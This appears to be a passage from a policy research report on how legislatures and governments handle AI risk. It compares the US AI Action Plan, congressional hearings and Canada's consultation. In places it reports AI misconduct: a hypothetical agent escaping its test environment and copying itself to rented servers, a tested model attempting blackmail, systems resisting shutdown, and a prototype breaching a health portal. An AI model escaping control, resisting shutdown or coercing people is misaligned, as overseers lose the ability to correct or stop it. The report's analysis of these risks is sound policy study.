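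Some of the groups most worried about catastrophe made their case in terms the administration was likely to accept. ARI (2025), an American advocacy group, told the White House that the most plausible catastrophic risks over the next four years were in biology and cybersecurity. It asked for a stronger AI Safety Institute, better defences against espionage at leading labs, and export controls that would reward secure development, and it presented all three as matters of national security. This may be an example of Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions", although ARI may simply have thought that misuse was the nearer danger.

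### What the White House kept

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which presents AI as a contest that would bring new medicines, materials, jobs and military strength. The White House promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan also includes several measures against severe risks.

Officials wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". They proposed a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), ways of controlling AI systems, and their resistance to attack. They wanted the United States to be able to use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. This is carriage, since a promoter of AI raised a safety problem because it hindered AI's use. It went further than most cases, because the research could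 also help people keep control of advanced systems.

In the innovation section of the plan, the White House asked federal agencies to develop better methods for testing AI systems and suggested that regulators might use such tests when applying existing law. In the section on diplomacy and security, it said that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for these dangers. The centre would work "in partnership with" developers, and the White House did not propose requiring companies to submit their models.

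Biosecurity received the firmest measure. Institutions that accept federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. The White House wanted to enforce this requirement rather than rely on "voluntary attestation". But the duty would fall on laboratories and DNA suppliers, not on AI companies.

Officials did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. The only "alignment" they proposed to test was whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points. They asked for plans to limit the damage if AI systems fail in critical services. Those plans could help after a loss of control but are not meant to prevent one.

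| What organisations asked for | What the White House proposed |
|---|---|
| Defence funding for research on reliable and explainable AI | A DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Federal testing of advanced models | Tests for weapons and cyber risks, in partnership with developers |
| Required testing by developers or outside auditors | No such duty |
| Reporting of incidents by AI labs | Voluntary sharing of information about security threats and weaknesses |
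| Location checks on exported chips | Exploration of location checks on advanced chips |

Requests for government research or testing did better than requests for rules that would bind AI developers. Australia's ministers similarly dropped the mandatory guardrails but funded a safety institute.

The number of people who raised a subject mattered little. Copyright dominated the individual comments, but the White House proposed nothing on it. The White House also asked for references to misinformation, diversity and climate change to be removed from a federal guide to managing AI risks. Its plan thus gave less weight to present harms than to weapons risks, the opposite of what many critics of extinction talk would expect. Framing AI as an international competition probably explains this better than framing it around benefits, since a rival state might use AI to build a weapon, while an illustrator's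 complaint about copying has no obvious bearing on a race with China.

Reactions followed the same pattern. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put testing frontier models for security risks first among the proposals he liked. According to Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, IBM's chief executive and Meta also welcomed parts of the plan, while over 100 civil society and academic groups signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

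None of this shows that the comments influenced the plan. Officials might have included biosecurity and model testing without reading the submissions, and companies could speak to them privately. The comparison does show that a government can put competition and benefits at the centre of a document and still propose action against catastrophic misuse. The evidence is less clear for loss of control. Organisations asked for tests and research that would help with it, and the White House accepted some of these but gave other reasons for them.

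### The case for regulating uses and not models

Many companies and sector bodies ask governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. They seldom deny that AI is risky. Their argument matters for the agenda because it affects which institutions legislatures choose to handle AI, and so which dangers are likely to be noticed.

The argument for regulating AI by use starts from the fact that one model can power thousands of products. Google told the White House that autocorrect does not carry the same risks or benefits as a healthcare application in an emergency room, so the degree of regulation should vary with the setting. IBM asked for controls on the "specific uses of AI that pose the greatest risk". According to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, IBM wanted policymakers to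 look for uses in which AI makes a "consequential decision", meaning one with significant legal or material effects on someone.

Regulators of medicines, banks and aircraft already understand the harms in their fields, and existing laws already cover many of them. In its *Response to Call for Input*, sent to a forum of British regulators in August 2026, the technology and communications trade association CCIA advises regulators to check those laws before writing new ones. If a gap remains, CCIA says, the remedy will often be specific to a sector and proportionate to the risk.

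Advocates then argue that rules on models would do harm without preventing much. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the White House that compliance rules "based on the math that an engineer uses" would deter small companies but would not change whether a criminal who uses AI for fraud is liable. It wanted the government to prohibit the harms and punish the people who cause them. CCIA similarly says that responsibility for misusing an AI tool should lie with the user, because companies that fear being sued for their customers' conduct will shut down legitimate activity.

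At the end of its submission, CCIA describes the gains from AI as "potentially very large, diverse and hard to predict", and concludes that society should accept some managed risk in pursuing them. It also expects better and more widely available models to reduce many risks, partly by making fewer errors and partly by helping platforms detect fraud.

The argument for regulating uses of AI is a good one for many harms. For a model that reads chest X-rays, a medical regulator knows how many missed tumours are tolerable, how doctors work, and when to withdraw a product. A single test for all AI models would be too strict for a spelling checker or too lax for radiology. Rules on uses also apply to people who run a downloaded model that its developer can no longer change. Even people who want strict rules for advanced models often accept most of this argument for risks such as biased lending or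 faulty diagnosis. In its reply to Australia's 2023 consultation, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, advised the government to address risks from particular applications through existing law. It also wanted a new expert body that could write, and possibly enforce, rules for the development of frontier models.

Loss of control is hard to address by regulating use, because the danger can arise before there is any use to regulate. Suppose a company is training an agent that escapes its test environment and copies itself to rented servers. No hospital or bank has bought the agent, so neither the health regulator nor the financial regulator has authority over the company. The agent has made no "consequential decision" about anyone's loan or job, so IBM's test would not cover it. Nor is there a user who could be held liable for misuse under CCIA's rule. A court might later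 find the company negligent, and laws against computer intrusion might apply, but no official would have had the job of checking the agent beforehand or the power to order the company to stop. OpenAI's 2026 breach of an Australian health portal, which involved a prototype in training, was a small example of harm from a model that had no customers.

Carvão and colleagues make a related point about American law, under which technology companies face antitrust cases and civil lawsuits. Both presuppose that a harm has already happened, and a society may prefer to prevent some harms. This objection is stronger when the harm is harder to reverse. For example, a patient can sue over a missed tumour, but a lawsuit would help little against an AI system that nobody can switch off.

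CCIA gives models some attention. Its list of good practice for developers includes safety frameworks that "halt deployment if models fail evaluations", and it notes that developers may already have had their models tested voluntarily by the UK AI Security Institute. It suggests that adequately funding the institute may be the best way to keep regulation evidence-based, so that sector regulators can concentrate on particular applications, because it says it will often not be "appropriate or credible" for every regulator to examine every layer of an AI system.

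That is a sensible division of labour, but it undermines the claim that sector regulators are enough. If a health regulator cannot credibly assess a general-purpose model, another body has to, and under CCIA's proposal that body would depend on the cooperation of the companies it tests. It could find that a model is dangerous and have no power to delay its release. CCIA was answering questions about consumer protection, which may explain why it wrote about errors, misuse and consent but not loss of control.

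The argument also assumes that regulators can find gaps in existing law one at a time. In 2025 the Gradient Institute objected to this approach when Australia's Productivity Commission recommended it for all forms of AI. The institute argued that credit-scoring models, which banks have used for decades, differ fundamentally from the most advanced general-purpose systems, whose capabilities change quickly and unpredictably. A regulator that reviews existing rules may therefore miss gaps that later capabilities create.

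Supporters of use-based rules can answer that model rules are also likely to become outdated, and that in 2023 or 2024 legislators had little evidence of dangers arising from models themselves. This answer was stronger then than it is now. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie accepts that the Labour Party's 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, but argues that AI systems have since become capable enough to justify such rules. The British technology department had already allowed for both approaches in its response to the 2023 consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024).

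The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health and care professions in Britain, answered a government call for evidence in January 2026. In its *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology AI Growth Lab* (2026), the Authority called regulation in health and social care fragmented and supported a cross-sector AI Growth Lab, partly because the lab could address "systemic issues that individual regulators may miss". It welcomed the scheme as a way to encourage innovation as well as protect the public, so its concern about gaps came from a body broadly in favour of AI in health care.

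A legislature that accepts the argument for regulating uses may send AI in hospitals to the health committee and AI in lending to the finance committee. Neither committee would have much reason to invite a researcher worried about an agent that nobody can shut down.

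## Hearings: who testifies and before which committee

More than 10,000 people and organisations wrote to the White House about its AI Action Plan, but a Senate panel usually hears three or four witnesses in a session, and the committee's leaders choose most of them. A risk that appears in dozens of submissions is not discussed at a hearing unless a witness or committee member brings it up.

### Three ideas that witnesses and senators shared

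*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings total 15 hours.

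Leach listed the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, universities or the media, then marked passages of testimony and grouped them by theme. Each passage counted as one statement and ran from one to six lines, most of them about three. Leach looked for understandings of AI shared by the people at the hearings, especially those based on older beliefs about technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest.

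Three arguments came up repeatedly in the hearings. Industry witnesses promised enormous benefits in medicine, education and climate policy, often from systems that nobody had built yet, and senators largely accepted the promises. Speakers also treated AI as inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Finally, speakers presented AI as a matter of national advantage. In their account, American companies build systems that carry American values, and strict regulation is something other countries do. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one.

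Leach argues that senators often dropped the witnesses' hedges. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." Two months later Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told another panel that "there are enormously productive uses" and named curing cancer first. If this happens often, committees become more certain of AI's benefits without any new evidence.

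### The quotations in context

The official transcripts make this pattern look weaker. In the transcript of the July 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal ends the same sentence by calling these "potentially productive uses", which Leach's quotation omits. He had also mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening statement in May, before Altman spoke, so he did not get the idea from Altman's testimony that day.

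Leach's other examples have similar problems. Senator Dick Durbin called AI's positive potential "enormous", but he spoke before any witness did and went straight on to say that the danger was "profound, as well", according to the transcript of the May hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Leach presents Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as a believer in benefits because he valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, but Russell's next sentence to the senators was about Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control. Senator Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing and the executive, Dally, did so at the third, so Booker cannot have been repeating him.

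Leach's main observation still holds, because senators and witnesses did share a belief that AI's benefits would be very large. But the examples do not show that industry taught senators this belief at the hearings, or that it made them forget the dangers. Blumenthal listed productive uses more than two hours into the July hearing, and he introduced the list by saying that "we haven't really talked about them much".

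Leach also gives no count of statements, so the paper doesn't show whether praise for AI took up half of the 15 hours or a twentieth. A test for displacement would need that figure first. The paper doesn't report a second coder either, and its witness totals are inconsistent. The methods section and the appendix give 21, but the discussion of benefits says that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix lists eight people simply as technology industry and five more with some past or present tie to it. One of the five is Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, who asked senators for licences and outside audits. Another is William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the hearing for insiders in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*). Counting such people as industry representatives makes the panels look more uniform than they were.

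Leach argues that talk of future benefits sidelined present harms such as discrimination, environmental damage from data centres, and scams, including automated scams against older people. But at the July hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar pressed a witness about fraudsters who clone a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother. Leach's complaint better fits environmental damage, which hardly comes up in the transcript.

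Of the three ideas, inevitability matters most for loss of control, because it rules out a pause as a remedy. Blumenthal told the July panel that some experts wanted to pause AI development and that "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, but neither replied, and the discussion moved on to China. Leach overstates the case in concluding that Blumenthal and Altman were unwilling to consider slowing the technology or limiting the companies. Altman had suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability, and Blumenthal wanted a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development. Both proposals would limit companies without stopping them.

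### Bengio, Russell and Amodei before the Senate

All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing warned about loss of control, so the hearing is a good test of how senators respond to such warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones from misuse in science and engineering, and the long-term risk that autonomous models might threaten humanity. He spent most of his opening statement on the medium term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and concluded that within two or three years AI might supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks.

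Bengio spoke directly about "loss of control of superhuman AIs". He said severe harm could come from malicious people or from a system whose strategies conflicted with human values. He asked for national and international rules and much more safety research. He also asked for separate research on defences against "rogue AIs", arguing that no regulation would be perfect.

Russell said that most of his work over the past decade had concerned one question: "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He said the trouble comes from systems that pursue badly specified objectives. Social media algorithms, for instance, learned to manipulate users because their designers had told them to maximise clicks. With language models, he added, nobody knows what the objectives are. He wanted a kill switch that operators must use if a system breaks into other computers or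 copies itself, and a power to recall systems that break the rules. All three witnesses mentioned AI's benefits in only a few sentences each.

Blumenthal took the warnings seriously. Before the witnesses spoke, he described a machine "programmed to resist any turning off" and called for an agency to research countermeasures. But his first question was about the next year's election because, he said, nothing focuses Congress's attention better.

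None of the other senators who asked questions raised loss of control. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, began by asking "who controls this technology", meaning who owned the companies, and questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. He later asked about chips from Taiwan and badly paid Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for OpenAI. Klobuchar asked about deepfakes, scams and researchers' access to social media data. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and Tennessee songwriters, and described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

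Blumenthal returned to the subject in the second round, asking whether humans could develop countermeasures against superhuman AI. Bengio estimated that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, and said that non-profit laboratories in several allied countries should work on defences against the remaining risk. Russell wanted computers to run only programs that they could prove safe. Blumenthal also asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a means of shutting a system down. Amodei said it should, because tests would sometimes pass a model that later proved dangerous. By the end, the chair had a list of fairly specific duties that witnesses supported, including incident reporting and the use of qualified testers.

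At the May hearing, Blumenthal turned a warning about human extinction into one about jobs. He read Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs, as did Christina Montgomery of IBM, who had come to argue for regulating uses of AI instead of the technology. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but did not elaborate. Blumenthal thanked him and called on Hawley, who asked about elections.

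In that exchange, a senator took a warning about human extinction to be about unemployment, which he already regarded as a problem and which voters could recognise. Nobody was promoting AI's benefits to avoid the question. In both hearings, extinction risk competed for time mainly with other harms. Australia's senators also spent much of their time on copyright and evasive technology companies.

### What each committee asks about

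In 2025 neither chamber of Congress had a standing committee on AI. Each committee takes up AI where it touches the committee's jurisdiction, the subjects and agencies that its chamber assigns to it. *AI on the Hill* (2025), a briefing for companies by the law firm Freshfields, counts six significant hearings in April 2025 alone.

A House education subcommittee discussed personalised lessons and help for pupils with special needs. Its members also worried about privacy, bias and the effect on children's critical thinking. A House Oversight subcommittee on economic growth and energy policy examined the electricity that data centres would need. Its Republican chair, Eric Burlison, wanted faster permits, while its senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost, raised civil liberties, copyright and the environment. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on old medical devices that hackers could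 attack, and members disagreed about whether the devices or federal staff cuts posed the bigger threat. Antitrust subcommittees in both chambers asked whether a few companies had too much power over digital markets.

Most of these hearings dealt with harm at length, but Freshfields does not mention loss of control in its account of any of them. Testimony about an AI agent that copies itself to rented servers would have been off topic in hearings on schools, electricity, medical devices or market power. Freshfields was writing for companies that wanted to know which rules might affect them, so it may have left out passing remarks about remote dangers.

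The Senate Commerce Committee has a wider remit. It oversees NIST, the federal standards agency, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its tests of frontier models. It could therefore question witnesses about loss of control within that remit. The official record of its 8 May 2025 hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), has a subtitle about strengthening American computing and innovation. Four company heads testified: Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), they urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

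Altman had proposed licensing to the Judiciary subcommittee almost exactly two years earlier, but now he said that requiring government approval before companies could release AI would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) described the later hearing as all about geopolitics, which gave him an occasion to talk about OpenAI's data centres abroad. Too much else changed between the two hearings to isolate the effect of the different committee. In the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), a policy analyst who had testified at three AI hearings attributed part of the shift to the Trump administration, which had repealed President Biden's order on AI and promised to promote the industry. The analyst, who favours light regulation, also judged that rivalry with China had become Congress's dominant concern about AI, and that worries about misuse persisted.

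In March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee put the benefit frame in the title of a hearing, "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses came from companies that make medical software, humanoid robots and industrial software. Brittany Ng of Siemens reported that AI had halved machine downtime. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year and that AI was already catching some dangerous conditions.

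The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was the least enthusiastic panelist, and he complained that the government had spent too little on AI research. The witnesses' disagreements thus ranged from calls for more adoption to calls for more investment. "Safety" in the hearing's title meant the safety of patients and workers whom AI might protect. The subcommittee's chair, Ted Budd, asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help their products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, sent written comments the day before asking for formal safety standards, but it had no seat on the panel.

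### A forum outside the committees

In 2023 the Senate briefly tried another arrangement. Chuck Schumer, then its Democratic majority leader, promised senators a series of "Insight Forums" because he thought ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists the topics he planned, including the workforce, copyright, privacy, national security and "Guarding against doomsday scenarios". Because the forums belonged to no committee, the most severe risks did not have to be framed as questions about health, energy or commerce.

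The session on risk, the eighth of nine forums, took place on the morning of 6 December 2023. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside one hour for long-term risks and another for solutions. He asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen, whether it could surpass the most intelligent people, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of human-level AI. He also asked speakers to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

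The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists a mixed group of speakers. They included Bengio and Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Martin Casado also attended. His investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, later told the White House not to regulate models.

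Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the sceptical case in detail in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. The statement compared fears of "God-like AI" with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider did not, and halting physics research would have been a mistake. Still, experts disagreed about AI and politicians could not tell who was right. Omaar therefore suggested that the government could fund an institute to define human-level AI, design tests for it and plan what to do if anyone built it, modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

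Senators could hear both that loss of control was a serious danger and that the danger was overblown, and decide between the two views. This kind of disagreement never came up in the sector hearings. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that Schumer said the speakers had been calmer than the public debate.

The forums also included talk of benefits. After the first one, which more than 60 senators attended, Schumer mentioned both doomsday scenarios and maximising the benefits within a few sentences. The Senate AI Working Group counted more than 150 experts who took part in the series.

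But a forum cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor. After the last sessions, Senator Mike Rounds said the organisers were considering "five or six" bills. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that committees would hold the hearings on them. Loss of control was on the forums' agenda for one morning, and then the work went back to committees with fixed jurisdictions.

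### Loss of control at a hearing about China

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, published in the official transcript as *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). The title suggested no interest in AI risks. The chair, John Moolenaar, opened by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and asked how the United States could stay ahead.

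The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, began with a benefit of AI, showing a picture of Ann Johnson, who was paralysed by a stroke and can speak again with the help of AI and a brain implant. He then turned to a chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and a film clip that he introduced as *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He said that nobody should release human-level AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe", and that he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act.

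Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the country was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme for "measuring loss of control risk and weaponization risk", and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. In the same statement he called for deregulation, faster adoption and a far more lethal military.

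Members of both parties asked about AI that misbehaves. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model tried to blackmail an engineer. When another Republican, Dusty Johnson, asked whether safety would slow the country down, Jack Clark of Anthropic compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which had helped American firms sell more cars.

Clark's answer is carriage, since he recommended safety as a way of winning. Beall's is closer to translation, since he described loss of control in terms familiar to a committee that deals with hostile powers, and proposed a remedy, secret testing, that such a committee would find natural. But this language can shift attention from the risk itself to rivalry with China. Krishnamoorthi moved straight from escaped machines to China's push to dominate human-level AI, so a member could easily have left thinking that the danger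 lay in who built the system. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, warned the committee against taking "counsel of our fears" and letting China overtake. The select committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot itself advance a bill, so its members were freer to explore the subject than to act on it.

### Remit or benefit frame

The sector hearings are the easiest to explain, because the committee's remit determines which risks come up and praise for AI makes little difference. Members of the education subcommittee were both enthusiastic and worried about AI, but only as it affected schools. If every witness had attacked AI, members would probably have heard more about bias and privacy but still nothing about loss of control.

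Committee responsibilities also affect what happens within a single hearing, because members bring their other work with them. At a July 2023 hearing, Senator Klobuchar asked mainly about elections, which were the responsibility of the Senate Rules Committee she chaired. Senator Blackburn asked on behalf of Nashville's musicians. Three experts had just warned that machines might escape human control, but neither senator had an existing bill, agency or group of constituents connected to that risk.

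The Commerce Committee offers the best evidence for the benefit frame's influence. Its subject matter allowed it to ask about dangerous models, but in 2026 its subcommittee chose a title and a panel that made the question unlikely. The frame may itself result from the chair's views, since a chair who believes that fears about AI are exaggerated will pick a hopeful title and invite manufacturers. Party control also changed between the Judiciary hearings and the Commerce ones. Separating these causes would require counting how often each risk came up in many hearings under different chairs. Leach's six hearings are not enough because they all came from one subcommittee in one Congress.

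Burlison and Frost offer a closer comparison. They had discussed power supplies for data centres in April 2025, and on 16 April 2026 they took part in a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", described in the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Burlison again praised the industry, saying he had never seen anything closer to *Star Trek* than one company's automated factories. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

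Frost feared that Congress would fail to act until it was too late. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse to let the American military use lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion, which the military would consider misalignment. Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank where Omaar worked, answered that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Other members asked about pornographic deepfakes and the handling of government data.

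The subcommittee had the same leaders as a year earlier, and its chair was just as enthusiastic, but the technology had changed. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company was restricting it to selected customers, and many members said that it worried them. A roundtable is less formal than a hearing, which may also have made it easier to ask about destruction. Still, once members had a current example, neither the subcommittee's economic remit nor a chair who admired the industry kept them from raising the question.

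## From submissions to official findings: Canada and the House of Lords

Someone has to condense the submissions to a consultation into a document short enough for ministers to read. Most people who write in never learn what became of their comments, and Aaronson and Moreno found that officials in Australia, the United States and Colombia did little to inform them. Canada's 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy is easier to follow because the government published the responses, its expert advisers' reports and its own summary, and released the strategy four months later.

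### Twenty-six questions in 31 days

The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran an online survey from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to ISED's official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 respondents gave over 64,600 answers, making the survey the largest consultation in the ministry's history. About 83 per cent of respondents wrote as individuals. ISED also received close to 300 papers and letters outside the survey.

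Fourteen of the 26 questions were about research, adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian firms. In one of these, ISED asked what support would make the country's AI champions "own the podium". Three questions dealt with safe AI and public trust, and three with security. Only two questions used the word "risk". One was about emerging security risks and future threats, and the other asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present", which treats risk mainly as an obstacle to trust. Still, either question was an obvious place to raise the fear of an AI system that nobody could stop.

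The Canadian Bar Association, the national lawyers' association, wrote in its submission, *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, that AI "has created an existential challenge for humanity". It put this under a question about attracting talented staff, then argued that Canada should pick one narrow field of AI and dominate it, as Taiwan did with computer chips. ISED sorted answers by question and by pillar, its name for the survey's eight themes, so a reader looking for views on safety might never have seen the remark. ISED's account of the talent pillar contains nothing like it, though one sentence in one submission was unlikely to appear in a national summary.

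The ministry also appointed a task force of experts and gave each member one of the eight themes. Legal scholar Teresa Scassa noted in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* that only three of the 26 members at the launch were assigned to safe AI and public trust. She concluded that the government already had a strategy and wanted recommendations to support it. The final task force had 28 members, four of them on that theme: a dean of engineering, the chief AI officer of the Canadian model developer Cohere, a specialist in media and democracy, and a law student. ISED had added the student after Black academics complained that the task force included no Black members.

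More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for a longer deadline, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. Some of the critics boycotted the consultation and organised a rival one, the People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026. Citizen Lab's *Want the Federal Government to Hear Your Thoughts on AI?* (2026) describes the rival consultation as a response to a rushed process that relied too much on industry. The boycott probably made ISED's data look more favourable to adoption by leaving out some campaigners' views. But the critics mainly complained about human rights, labour and the lack of real public dialogue, so their absence does little to explain any silence on loss of control.

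### Sorting by language model

ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages and required the system to put at least 90 per cent of answers in the right category. ISED then took some of the summary's text directly from the system's output. For Treasury Board's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*, Canadian officials had already used Microsoft Copilot to help synthesise online submissions from a 2024 consultation. Scassa thinks other departments have probably used AI in similar ways without disclosing it.

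ISED's 90 per cent standard does little to ensure that answers on rare subjects are classified correctly. It allows 6,460 of the 64,600 answers to be misfiled. If one answer in 200, or 323 in all, concerned loss of control, the system could have misfiled all of them and still passed easily. ISED did not publish success rates for separate categories. *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, by the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, lists other omissions, including the prompts, the criteria for each category and the thresholds. If the list of themes had no category for loss of control, even a perfect classifier would have filed those answers under something else, such as "safety" or "regulation".

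Research gives some reason to worry that language models underrepresent unusual opinions in summaries. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two policy questions and asked respondents whether they thought theirs was a minority view. When models summarised each set, every model represented the minority views less well than other views. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of European Parliament debates, describes a related weakness, that models make poor use of material in the middle of a long text.

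ISED's method may have avoided part of this problem, because a system that labels answers one at a time cannot skip any. Outside experts also suggested using the task force's reports to help find "meaningful minority opinions" among the public's answers, but that would help only with opinions that a task force member shared.

People also leave things out of summaries. The Australian senators omitted loss of control from their conclusions and, as far as their report shows, did not use a language model. The advantage of Canada's approach is that outsiders can check the summary without filing an access request, because ISED posted the answers and all 32 task force reports online at about the same time.

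### What the summary kept

In the part of the summary on safe AI and public trust, ISED listed concerns about bias, privacy, lost jobs and the environmental cost of data centres. Under security, it added misuse in sensitive sectors, misinformation and weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and included proposals for strict liability laws and for keeping a human involved in decisions. It did not mention loss of control, catastrophe or superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities overall).

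ISED also gave almost no numbers. It wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent and that worries about premature deployment were "widespread", but did not say how many people held either view. So readers cannot tell whether a subject is missing because nobody raised it, because a few hundred people did and officials thought that too few, or because the system filed it elsewhere.

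In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Geist (2026) tested ISED's summary of the experts' advice by giving the 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity. Geist reports that the experts agreed on the importance of trust but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, and others feared that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. ISED's summary presented trust as a goal that everyone shared. But Geist found that it also toned down the experts who were most impatient for adoption, who had blamed slow procurement and delayed funding for Canada's lag. Geist relied on AI summaries too, so the comparison has some of the same weaknesses as ISED's summary. If the comparison is right, ISED softened strong views on both sides more than it favoured the benefits of AI.

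In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa notes that more was lost between the body of the summary and its conclusion. Respondents had called for "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, "strict regulation, penalties for non-compliance." In the conclusion, ISED wrote of "regulatory clarity" and a general consensus on certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy. Scassa calls this a convenient consensus around what the government probably intended anyway. That is a fair reading of most of the page, though ISED did keep the request for strict liability laws, under security.

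### Counting the words

For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists at BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, used software to find common words in the answers, built a list of keywords for each of four themes, and counted the entries that contained them. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. By theme, the shares were 35 per cent for economic growth, 32 per cent for ethical harms, 27 per cent for environmental harms and 21 per cent for productivity. The most common family of words was "ethics", "ethical" and "ethically".

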